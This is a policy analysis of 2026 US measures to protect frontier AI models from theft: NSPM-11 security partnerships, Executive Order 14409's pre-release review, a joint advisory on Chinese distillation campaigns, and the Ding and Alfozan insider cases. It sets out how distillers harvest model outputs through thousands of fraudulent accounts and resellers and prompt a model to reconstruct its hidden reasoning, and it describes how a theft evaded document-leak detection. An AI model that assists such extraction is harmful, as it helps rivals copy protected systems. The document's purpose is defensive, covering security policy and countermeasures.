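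Both directives followed a scare over AI and hacking. In April, Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Such models make theft more dangerous because anyone who copies one gets a hacking tool as well as a trade secret.

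### The partnerships in NSPM-11

Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave four officials 120 days, until October 3, to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation. The officials are the secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the director of the NSA, who is to act through the agency's AI Security Center.

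The officials had to form partnerships, but the memorandum does not require any particular kind of help. It lists six kinds that the partnerships "may include", so an agency that only sent one company an occasional warning would arguably have complied.

Threat intelligence includes technical traces, such as the internet addresses a foreign hacking group uses, and warnings about what the group wants. A company can block an address the day it receives it. Warnings about particular engineers are harder to share without security clearances, which Anthropic asked for in 2025 and the memorandum does not mention.

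The memorandum does not specify which kind of simulated attack it means by joint "AI red-team exercises". AI researchers generally use the phrase for attempts to make a model misbehave, for example by persuading it to ignore its safeguards. Security staff use "red team" for people who try to break into an organization, and only this kind of exercise shows whether a spy could copy the model's weights.

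Help with vetting personnel is the item that most directly addresses insider threats. A company can check an applicant's criminal record and call former employers, but it can't search intelligence files. The Defense Department already runs most of the federal government's background investigations, so it has the staff and systems for this work. The help could range from advice on warning signs to checking every engineer's name against classified databases. If agencies ran such checks, a company might have to reject someone without knowing why, and a mistaken match could ruin an innocent person's career. Researchers born abroad would probably bear most of that risk. Section 4(c) has no rules on consent, appeals, or what information an agency may keep about the people it checks.

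The fourth item is joint security research that the private sector "cannot undertake alone". One example would be testing a company's defenses against attack methods that only intelligence agencies know about. The Energy Department could contribute a lot here, because its national laboratories have very large computers and long experience guarding nuclear weapons secrets.

The memorandum also offers physical and cyber protection for "our Nation's data centers". This wording is broad enough to include cloud providers and data-center operators, whom the Action Plan's sentence on developers left out.

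The last item is technical support like that given to defense contractors. The NSA offers those contractors free services, such as scanning their internet-facing systems for weaknesses and blocking connections to known malicious sites. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies in about four years and was already forming a smaller number of partnerships with important AI companies. Some of the partnerships that exist in 2026 may therefore not have resulted from NSPM-11 or the Action Plan.

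This list is much more useful than the Action Plan's call to "collaborate". It includes the staff screening and possibly the break-in tests that IFP had proposed, but not the security commitments that IFP wanted in return. It sets no target level of security, provides no new money, and does not guarantee confidentiality for what a company reveals about its own weaknesses. Agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", which only weakly addresses IAPS's complaint about a maze of offices.

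### The shift toward the NSA

The list of lead agencies changed considerably between the plan and the two directives.

| | Action Plan's sentence on developers | Executive Order 14409, section 3 | NSPM-11, section 4(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | Defense, DHS, CAISI, other intelligence agencies | Treasury, Defense through the NSA, DHS through CISA | Defense, Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA |
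| Role of CAISI or its parent, NIST | CAISI is a lead | NIST is consulted | None |
| Deadline | None | August 1, 2026 | October 3, 2026 |
| Main activity | Collaboration on security | Government access to unreleased models | Partnerships, with six optional kinds of help |
| Insiders | A risk to companies | A risk to address when government gets access | Help with vetting personnel |

The Secretary of Homeland Security and the FBI director both received NSPM-11, but section 4(c) assigns neither of them a task. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, is not on the list of recipients.

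A month earlier, CAISI had seemed to be the government's main contact with the industry. On May 5 it announced new testing agreements with technology companies, in addition to those with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report from the same month that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing. After the executive order, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) addressed reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

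The best argument for the NSA is its competence. Its job includes studying foreign hackers, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models. Protection against espionage also depends on secret information that the NSA has and a standards agency mostly lacks.

But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and it wants the models for that work. Officials told the New York Times that the agency was using Mythos to test US military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A company that asks the NSA for help is therefore also dealing with a customer that has its own uses for the company's models. Some of the company's foreign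 customers may dislike that relationship.

The executive order also has the NSA's director decide which models qualify for government review, under a classified standard that the NSA helps write. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that this gives the NSA a role in both setting the standard and applying it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centers do the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing which companies get early access. These are good criticisms of a testing program, since the public has an interest in the results, but they matter less for a warning that a spy has targeted a particular company, because almost nobody should see it.

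### Early access under Executive Order 14409

The White House called off the order's first signing ceremony in May, about three hours before it was due to start, after David Sacks phoned the president with industry concerns that voluntary review could turn into licensing, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). The paper described the draft as about as mild an intervention as a serious government response could be. The version Trump signed two weeks later was nearly identical, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), but the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported that Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because labs could now take part without delaying releases.

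The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process in section 3:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
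3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, for example by letting a bank or power company fix its systems before hackers have a similar tool.

The order rules out using the section to create mandatory licensing. But Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies that decline the program still can't decline the label.

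The third step makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements most naturally cover people who gain access through the program, such as a government tester who might copy a model or tell someone about it. They do not govern how the developer manages its own engineers.

The order does not direct any agency to help developers prevent theft, although its opening policy statement mentions protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The cybersecurity clearinghouse it creates deals with software flaws. Its section on crime directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. An employee who copied model weights onto a drive without using AI would fall outside that priority, although ordinary trade-secret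 law would still apply.

### New holders, new places to leak

Giving more people access to a model and storing it on more systems gives foreign intelligence services more people to recruit and more systems to hack. The review also takes place in the weeks before release, when a stolen copy is especially valuable because defenders have not yet used the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

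The risk of a leak can add up quickly as more parties get access, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of losing a model's secrets in the month before release. It then gives access to the government, which has a 1% chance of leaking them, and to 20 trusted partners with a 0.5% chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with the government alone and about 12% with the partners as well. Although each partner is less likely to leak than the developer, together they add far more risk than the government does.

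The number of outside users can be much higher than 20. By early June, Anthropic was extending its own early-access program for Mythos to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

The kind of access determines what can leak. If the model stays on the developer's servers and testers send it questions, a disloyal tester can reveal what the model can do, pass on flaws it has found, or share a password with someone who wants to distill it, but can't steal the weights. If the government runs its own copy, the weights are stored in a second place, and the developer may not be able to see who opens the files. Defense One notes that "access" at the NSA could mean either arrangement.

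Secrets can also be stolen from secure buildings. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied a huge number of classified NSA documents before leaving the country in 2013. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the agency, and other hackers used one of them in worldwide attacks in 2017. A stolen model with strong hacking abilities could do similar damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. It added that companies in the program might face more probing questions about their models' design and training data, and the answers would also need protecting.

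The unpublished rules for the review reduce the risk. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they limit employees' access to the models and require high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses them. Logs help catch leakers and may deter them. The article leaves unclear whether the access limits cover government employees, company employees or both. If they cover the developer's staff, the program would restrict insiders at the company itself, at least for a month.

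The shorter review period also helps because the government would hold fewer unreleased models at a time. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model went through a full review, the government would hold about six unreleased models at a time under a 90-day period and two under a 30-day one. But the Congressional Research Service notes that testers might miss something in a shorter review.

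Even so, some extra exposure may be worth accepting. If a model can break into hospital computer systems, giving the hospitals' defenders early access could prevent more harm than it risks. The Federation of American Scientists' outside assessors would add another holder, though the centers it has in mind already operate secure facilities. Each user should get only the access the job requires, which for most partners would mean using the model remotely.

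### What existed after the deadlines

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the access framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but officials would not disclose the contents. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework. An official said the administration wouldn't "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified.

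Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies reviewed the framework with officials the next day, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The title quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that companies outside the process could not see the details.

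According to Axios, the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, terms it does not clearly define. It excludes open-weight models, although these also need protection until they are released.

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and that many conversations with frontier companies were under way. Kosiba did not name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not show the voluntary program was fully operating.

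CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished in September. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

By December it was clear that the government was reviewing unreleased models in some way. VandeHei reported, without naming sources, that the NSA examined them more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared the arrangement to a "secret regulatory regime".

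Even less is public about the partnerships under NSPM-11. No agency appears to have announced one by the October 3 deadline. The memorandum does not require an announcement, and it called for a classified annex within 90 days that may contain more detail. Kosiba's conversations could have included security help, but the published remarks were about getting access to models.

Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's reporting, described about six Anthropic engineers working at the NSA in June. They were there to help the agency use Mythos for intelligence work, so their presence gives little indication of whether the agency was helping Anthropic keep spies out.

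VandeHei also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because it feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three did. VandeHei notes that the labs secure themselves, and nothing in the account suggests that the agencies offered to help guard the results, though such help could have been kept secret. The companies were still reporting to CAISI, even though section 4(c) does not mention it.

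### How voluntary the program is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that these actions made the program voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what could happen to one that fell out with the government.

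The argument is persuasive about releases, but it does not show that the government used the same pressure to make companies protect their weights. Forlini reported that the government worked with Anthropic to "fortify security" before the models came back. That phrase could mean better protection against theft or stronger safeguards against customers who misuse the models.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the informal approach at a conference in August. He claimed that regulation would strangle growth and be obsolete within 48 hours, and he wanted a flexible structure for sharing information instead. That objection is reasonable for rules that depend on what the newest model can do, but some security rules would stay useful for longer. For example, requiring two people to approve any copying of a model's weights would make as much sense next year as it does now.

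Frazier and Rozenshtein had supported the draft order partly because the alternative was government access through back channels, on terms that officials set case by case. The order was supposed to replace that with a settled process. The companies in the program may now have such a process, but nobody outside the program can check whether officials follow it.

Experts disagreed about how much the two directives changed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw them as a turn from giving companies a relatively free hand toward a "custodial" stance. Whitford and Dress thought the White House's departure from the Action Plan was fueling market uncertainty, though they wrote before either deadline had passed. On military AI more broadly, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change between NSPM-11 and the Biden memorandum it replaced.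 The Council on Foreign Relations published his assessment alongside Nguyen's in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

### Offering help and threatening contracts

Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 also directs the heads of defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts this rule and the offer of security partnerships in the same bullet point.

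Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, saw the two directives as parts of one strategy. In his view, the government can't build frontier models itself, so it offers companies contracts and security help as incentives while keeping the option to terminate the contracts. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements.

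Anthropic is the obvious test case. It refused to drop contractual limits on using its models for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Meanwhile, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, got exceptions to keep using Anthropic's models.

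This matters for espionage because China would gain just as much from stealing an Anthropic model during a contract dispute with the Pentagon as after a settlement. Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company, and one could also ask how it would benefit from leaving that company less protected.

The memorandum partly deals with this problem. Agency heads can grant exceptions to the termination rule for up to a year, and "threat intelligence sharing" is one of the permitted reasons. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Section 4(c) also doesn't require a partner to have a contract, so an agency could end a purchase and still send warnings. But a company usually gets permission to hold classified material because government work requires it. If the contract ended without an exception,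 the agency might struggle to share its most useful intelligence.

The larger problem may be that companies become less candid. To get help, a company would have to disclose where its defenses are weak to departments that buy its products and can cancel its contracts. Poor security is not among the grounds for termination, although the memorandum's policies require the AI that agencies adopt to be secure. Executive Order 14409 calls for confidentiality rules, and the Senate's S. 4615 would exempt what companies share from public-records requests, but Section 4(c) offers no comparable protection. A company on good terms with the Pentagon may not worry much about this, but one that expects a dispute might keep quiet about a break-in.

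The rule against disabling systems also creates security risks. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off. The surest way for the government to prevent that is to hold its own copy, which adds another place where the weights could be stolen. And if the developer discovered that someone had tampered with the model, it would need approval before making a material change to the military's version. The Pentagon has a legitimate reason for the rule, because soldiers can't rely on a system that a company might withdraw during an operation. The Pentagon and developers could reconcile security with reliability by agreeing on emergency repairs in their contracts.

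Congress could find out how the partnerships work in practice, and the Congressional Research Service listed them among the activities Congress might oversee. Such oversight may have become harder on November 20, when Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their dealings with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring's summary of the order, contractors must withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged.

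## The September 2026 warning about copying models by distillation

Agencies did not disclose any security help they gave individual AI companies in the summer of 2026. The clearest public example of federal help came on September 8, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying abilities from American models since at least late 2024. The models included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

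The agencies accepted that distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a legitimate technique. But they said the six companies had evaded access restrictions to extract billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

### How distillation works

A company that wants to copy a rival's model this way goes through three steps:

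1. It writes prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as fixing software or analyzing data.
2. It sends the prompts to the stronger model and saves the answers.
3. It trains its own model to reproduce those answers.

Distillation prompts can look harmless. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives an example that any customer might write, telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

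The second step needs many accounts because one account would soon hit its usage limit. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies use resellers, which the agencies call "transfer stations". Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

In the third step, the weaker model reads each prompt and predicts the stronger model's answer one token at a time. Training adjusts its weights, written θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

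$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \ln p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\; y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is the t-th token of the stronger model's answer, and $y_{i,<t}$ are the tokens before it. $p_\theta$ is the probability that the weaker model assigns to the token the stronger model produced.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the weaker model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 2.41, and the model would produce the whole answer 9% of the time. Training pushes hardest on the second token, which had the lowest probability. If the probabilities rise to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.63 and the model produces the whole answer 53% of the time. Over millions of answers, the model also learns patterns that it can apply to new questions.

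According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a developer distilling its own model can train on the stronger model's internal probabilities or activations. These are better training material than the output alone. If the stronger model gave one word a 70% probability and another 30%, the developer can see both numbers, while an outsider usually sees only the word the model produced.

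Outsiders therefore want the model's chain of thought, the written steps leading to an answer, because it contains much more of the method. Developers often hide it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The agencies also count this kind of use as distillation, although the formula doesn't describe it.

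### How it differs from stealing weights

Someone stealing model weights has to break into the company's systems or get help from an insider, while a distiller uses the product, often under a false name. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the agencies as asking developers to treat the model's answers as a way secrets can leak. A developer can't close that route completely without withdrawing the product.

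Distillation also produces only a partial imitation of the abilities the distiller asked about, whereas someone who steals the weights gets every ability of the original, including those nobody thought to test. The distiller still needs its own base model, engineers and chips, but it can repeat the process with each new release. When Anthropic released a model while MiniMax was collecting answers, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

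Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. A thief could also strip the safeguards from stolen weights, so the concern applies to both kinds of copying.

AI companies have a weaker legal case against distillation than against the theft of model weights. Distillation is not itself illegal, and the case against the Chinese companies rests largely on terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. Anthropic's February accusation cited breaches of those terms and of its regional restrictions. Anthropic can close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, though it might struggle to collect damages from a company in China. The use of false identities could support a fraud claim, and using deceptive prompts to extract a model's hidden reasoning might support a trade-secret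 claim, but both are less straightforward than prosecuting someone who copied the weights.

Congress has considered adding penalties. On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require assessments of distillation attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them.

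### The evidence

Suspicion of DeepSeek goes back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models, with new methods to hide it, Defense One (2026) reported. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

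Anthropic published the most detail. In February it said three Chinese companies had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, two days after the advisory, it released its *Threat intelligence report September 2026*, which described a much bigger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* puts that campaign's total at 151 million exchanges.

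| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic disclosed them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 | September 2026 |

CyberScoop reported that the Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day at that peak, while accounts in the February campaigns averaged under 700 over the whole campaign. DeepSeek, the best known of the companies, accounted for about 1% of the February exchanges.

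Outsiders can't check these attributions, because the logs belong to Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and uses the attacks to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. But its claims are fairly specific. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Several American developers separately reported similar activity, so it is hard to believe that the whole thing is a misreading of ordinary traffic.

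The White House had taken up the issue before the advisory. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent agency heads a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which he blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" for industrial-scale distillation, without naming any companies. He promised more information-sharing, help with detection and work on ways to hold offenders accountable, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). In June, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

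The September advisory went further by listing which American models each company had copied and for what purpose, but some of the details are questionable. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but the advisory's dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases for free under a permissive license, so Moonshot didn't need fake accounts to use it.

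The claim about Beijing is also weakly supported. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies gave no direct evidence of state direction and presented Beijing's awareness as an inference. These weaknesses do not undermine the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details about any one model.

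### The recommended defenses

The agencies first recommended better detection. A developer can compare what an account pays with how much it uses, and flag new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage. It can also look for groups of accounts with matching timing and behavior.

The agencies also recommended giving suspected distillers less useful answers. A developer might shorten the reasoning, vary the style or reach the correct answer by a different path. The developer would not tell the customer, because a distiller who knew about the change would switch to another account. But the agencies wanted developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

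Degrading answers for suspected distillers could harm many innocent customers if the detector is not very accurate. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.5% of the other accounts. It would flag 900 distillers and about 5,000 innocent customers, who would pay full price for worse answers without knowing why. Degrading answers only when several independent signs point to distillation would be safer. Even then, the agencies warned that Chinese companies already test the quality of what they collect to spot such countermeasures.

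The third recommendation was for developers, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they see. A company that spreads its requests over five providers may look like an ordinary customer to each of them.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new technical defenses had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and the estimate refers to reasoning tokens. Distillers may therefore still be collecting many final answers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects.

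### How much distillation explains

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models. Just Security quotes an earlier, more modest claim by Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, that such theft was "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

Anthropic acknowledges that AI labs routinely distill their own models, and CyberScoop notes that researchers and companies also distill other developers' systems in legitimate work. It adds that American AI companies face lawsuits from writers and artists over the use of copyrighted work in training, which makes their complaint about copying look selective. But neither point rebuts the charge that the Chinese companies used thousands of fake accounts. China's embassy dismissed the April memorandum's claims as "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's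 claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the dispute as a sign of American unease about China's advances, especially in open-source models.

The number of queries alone doesn't show how much the copying helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of data compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens it used to train V3, but the later stages of training, which shape how a model reasons and answers, use much less data. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes using about 800,000 examples in one such stage, so 150,000 good answers could make a real difference.

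Cost comparisons don't settle the question either. The agencies called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. That objection is fair, but they offered no estimate of their own.

The best test of how much distillation matters would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the Chinese companies could do. The new defenses may provide a rougher test. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation is the core of Chinese development, the six companies should fall further behind as American developers block it. But a chip shortage could also set them back, and companies shut out of Claude could turn to a less protected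 American model. For now, the evidence better supports calling distillation one important cause of Chinese progress than calling it "the critical core".

### What the agencies left to the companies

The advisory is close to what the Action Plan's sentence on AI developers called for. Agencies passed on information about a threat and left companies to protect themselves. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urging AI companies to "take immediate steps to safeguard their platforms". The advisory came with no orders, funding or penalties. CAISI, one of the plan's leads for this work, was not among the advisory's authors.

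Some of the advisory's information had come from the industry. In February, Anthropic had described MiniMax's 24-hour switch and the large networks of fake accounts, along with its own work on detection, countermeasures and sharing technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers. Anthropic probably learned little from the advisory about how to respond. The advisory would be more useful to a smaller developer, or to a cloud company that resells several models and had not thought of its customers as a security problem.

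The government could have added most by helping companies share information, because no single developer can see a whole campaign. But as SecureWorld observes, the agencies did not specify who should convene the companies or what legal protection they would need. Rivals that exchange customer data have to worry about privacy and antitrust law, and the three agencies have no power to grant the antitrust exemptions that IST had asked for.

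## Two insider cases: the Google files and the OpenAI recording device

Unlike a distiller, who works from outside through the company's public product, an insider already has a badge and a login. Two federal prosecutions give an idea of what someone can do with that access. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Alfozan has not been tried and is presumed innocent, so the account of his conduct below is what prosecutors allege.

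### What Ding took

Ding stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the hardware and software behind Google's models: its custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a special network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The department's list of trade secrets does not include model weights. The documents may have been worth more than weights to a Chinese company, because knowing how to link thousands of chips stays useful after any one model is out of date, especially in a country that can't freely buy the best American chips.

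Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded the pages from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive. He told investors he could copy Google's supercomputer technology, adapt it and build his own machine. He moved the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

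In the original indictment of March 2024, prosecutors alleged that Ding avoided notice by pasting text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Google caught a later upload in early December 2023, but Ding told a company investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. In late December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which had gone unnoticed for about 19 months.

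Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, and after an 11-day trial the jury found him guilty of all 14. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10, and Judge Vince Chhabria decides the sentence.

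Economic espionage is the harder charge to prove, because the thief must have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding's application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai made this easier for prosecutors, because he wrote in it that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. A thief who puts less in writing might escape the charge. S. 4615, the Senate intelligence bill, would narrow this gap.

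The verdict came almost three years after the last upload to the cloud account, which supports Arnold's objection to relying on prosecutions.

### What might have stopped Ding

Tighter monitoring of copying looks like the best safeguard, but common methods could have missed the Google files. Companies use software that checks outgoing files for confidential material, often by looking for labels or matches with known documents. Pasting the text into a new file removes the label and may prevent a match. The volume would not have stood out either, since 2,000 pages over a year is about eight per working day. An upload from Google's own network to Google's own cloud service also probably looked like ordinary traffic.

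A simple rule barring work laptops from sending anything to personal cloud accounts would have worked better than a clever detector. Employees would find this annoying, and a determined thief could still photograph the screen, but photographing 2,000 pages is slow and other people might notice.

This kind of theft is harder to guard against than the theft of weights, which involves much more data. A transfer of a terabyte is conspicuous, and a company can cap how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights, but no such cap would stop someone from taking eight pages a day.

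Narrower access would have reduced the damage, since few engineers need documents on everything from chip design to network cards. It would not have prevented all of it, because Ding needed some of these files for his job.

Background checks before hiring would probably have found nothing, because the Chinese job talks revealed at trial began after he joined Google. Later checks could have found more, since he was running another company while employed and advertising the fact to investors. A rule requiring staff to disclose outside jobs, along with occasional searches of company registers and conference programs, might have exposed him months earlier.

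A colleague could also have exposed Ding. According to the 2024 indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in December 2023, at Ding's request, to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China. The colleague may have seen this as a small favor. Insider-threat training is partly meant to get employees to report such favors.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The basic sequence of events comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) and ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025.

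| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August 17 to September 16 | Alfozan asks a productivity tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives meet | Prosecutors' allegation |
| September 24 to 30 | A chatbot account associated with his wife receives questions about building, hiding and remotely using a recorder | Prosecutors' allegation |
| About September 28 | Someone plugs a recorder into a USB port behind a conference-room television | OpenAI's finding |
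| September 30 | OpenAI staff find it, hidden in toilet paper | OpenAI and prosecutors |
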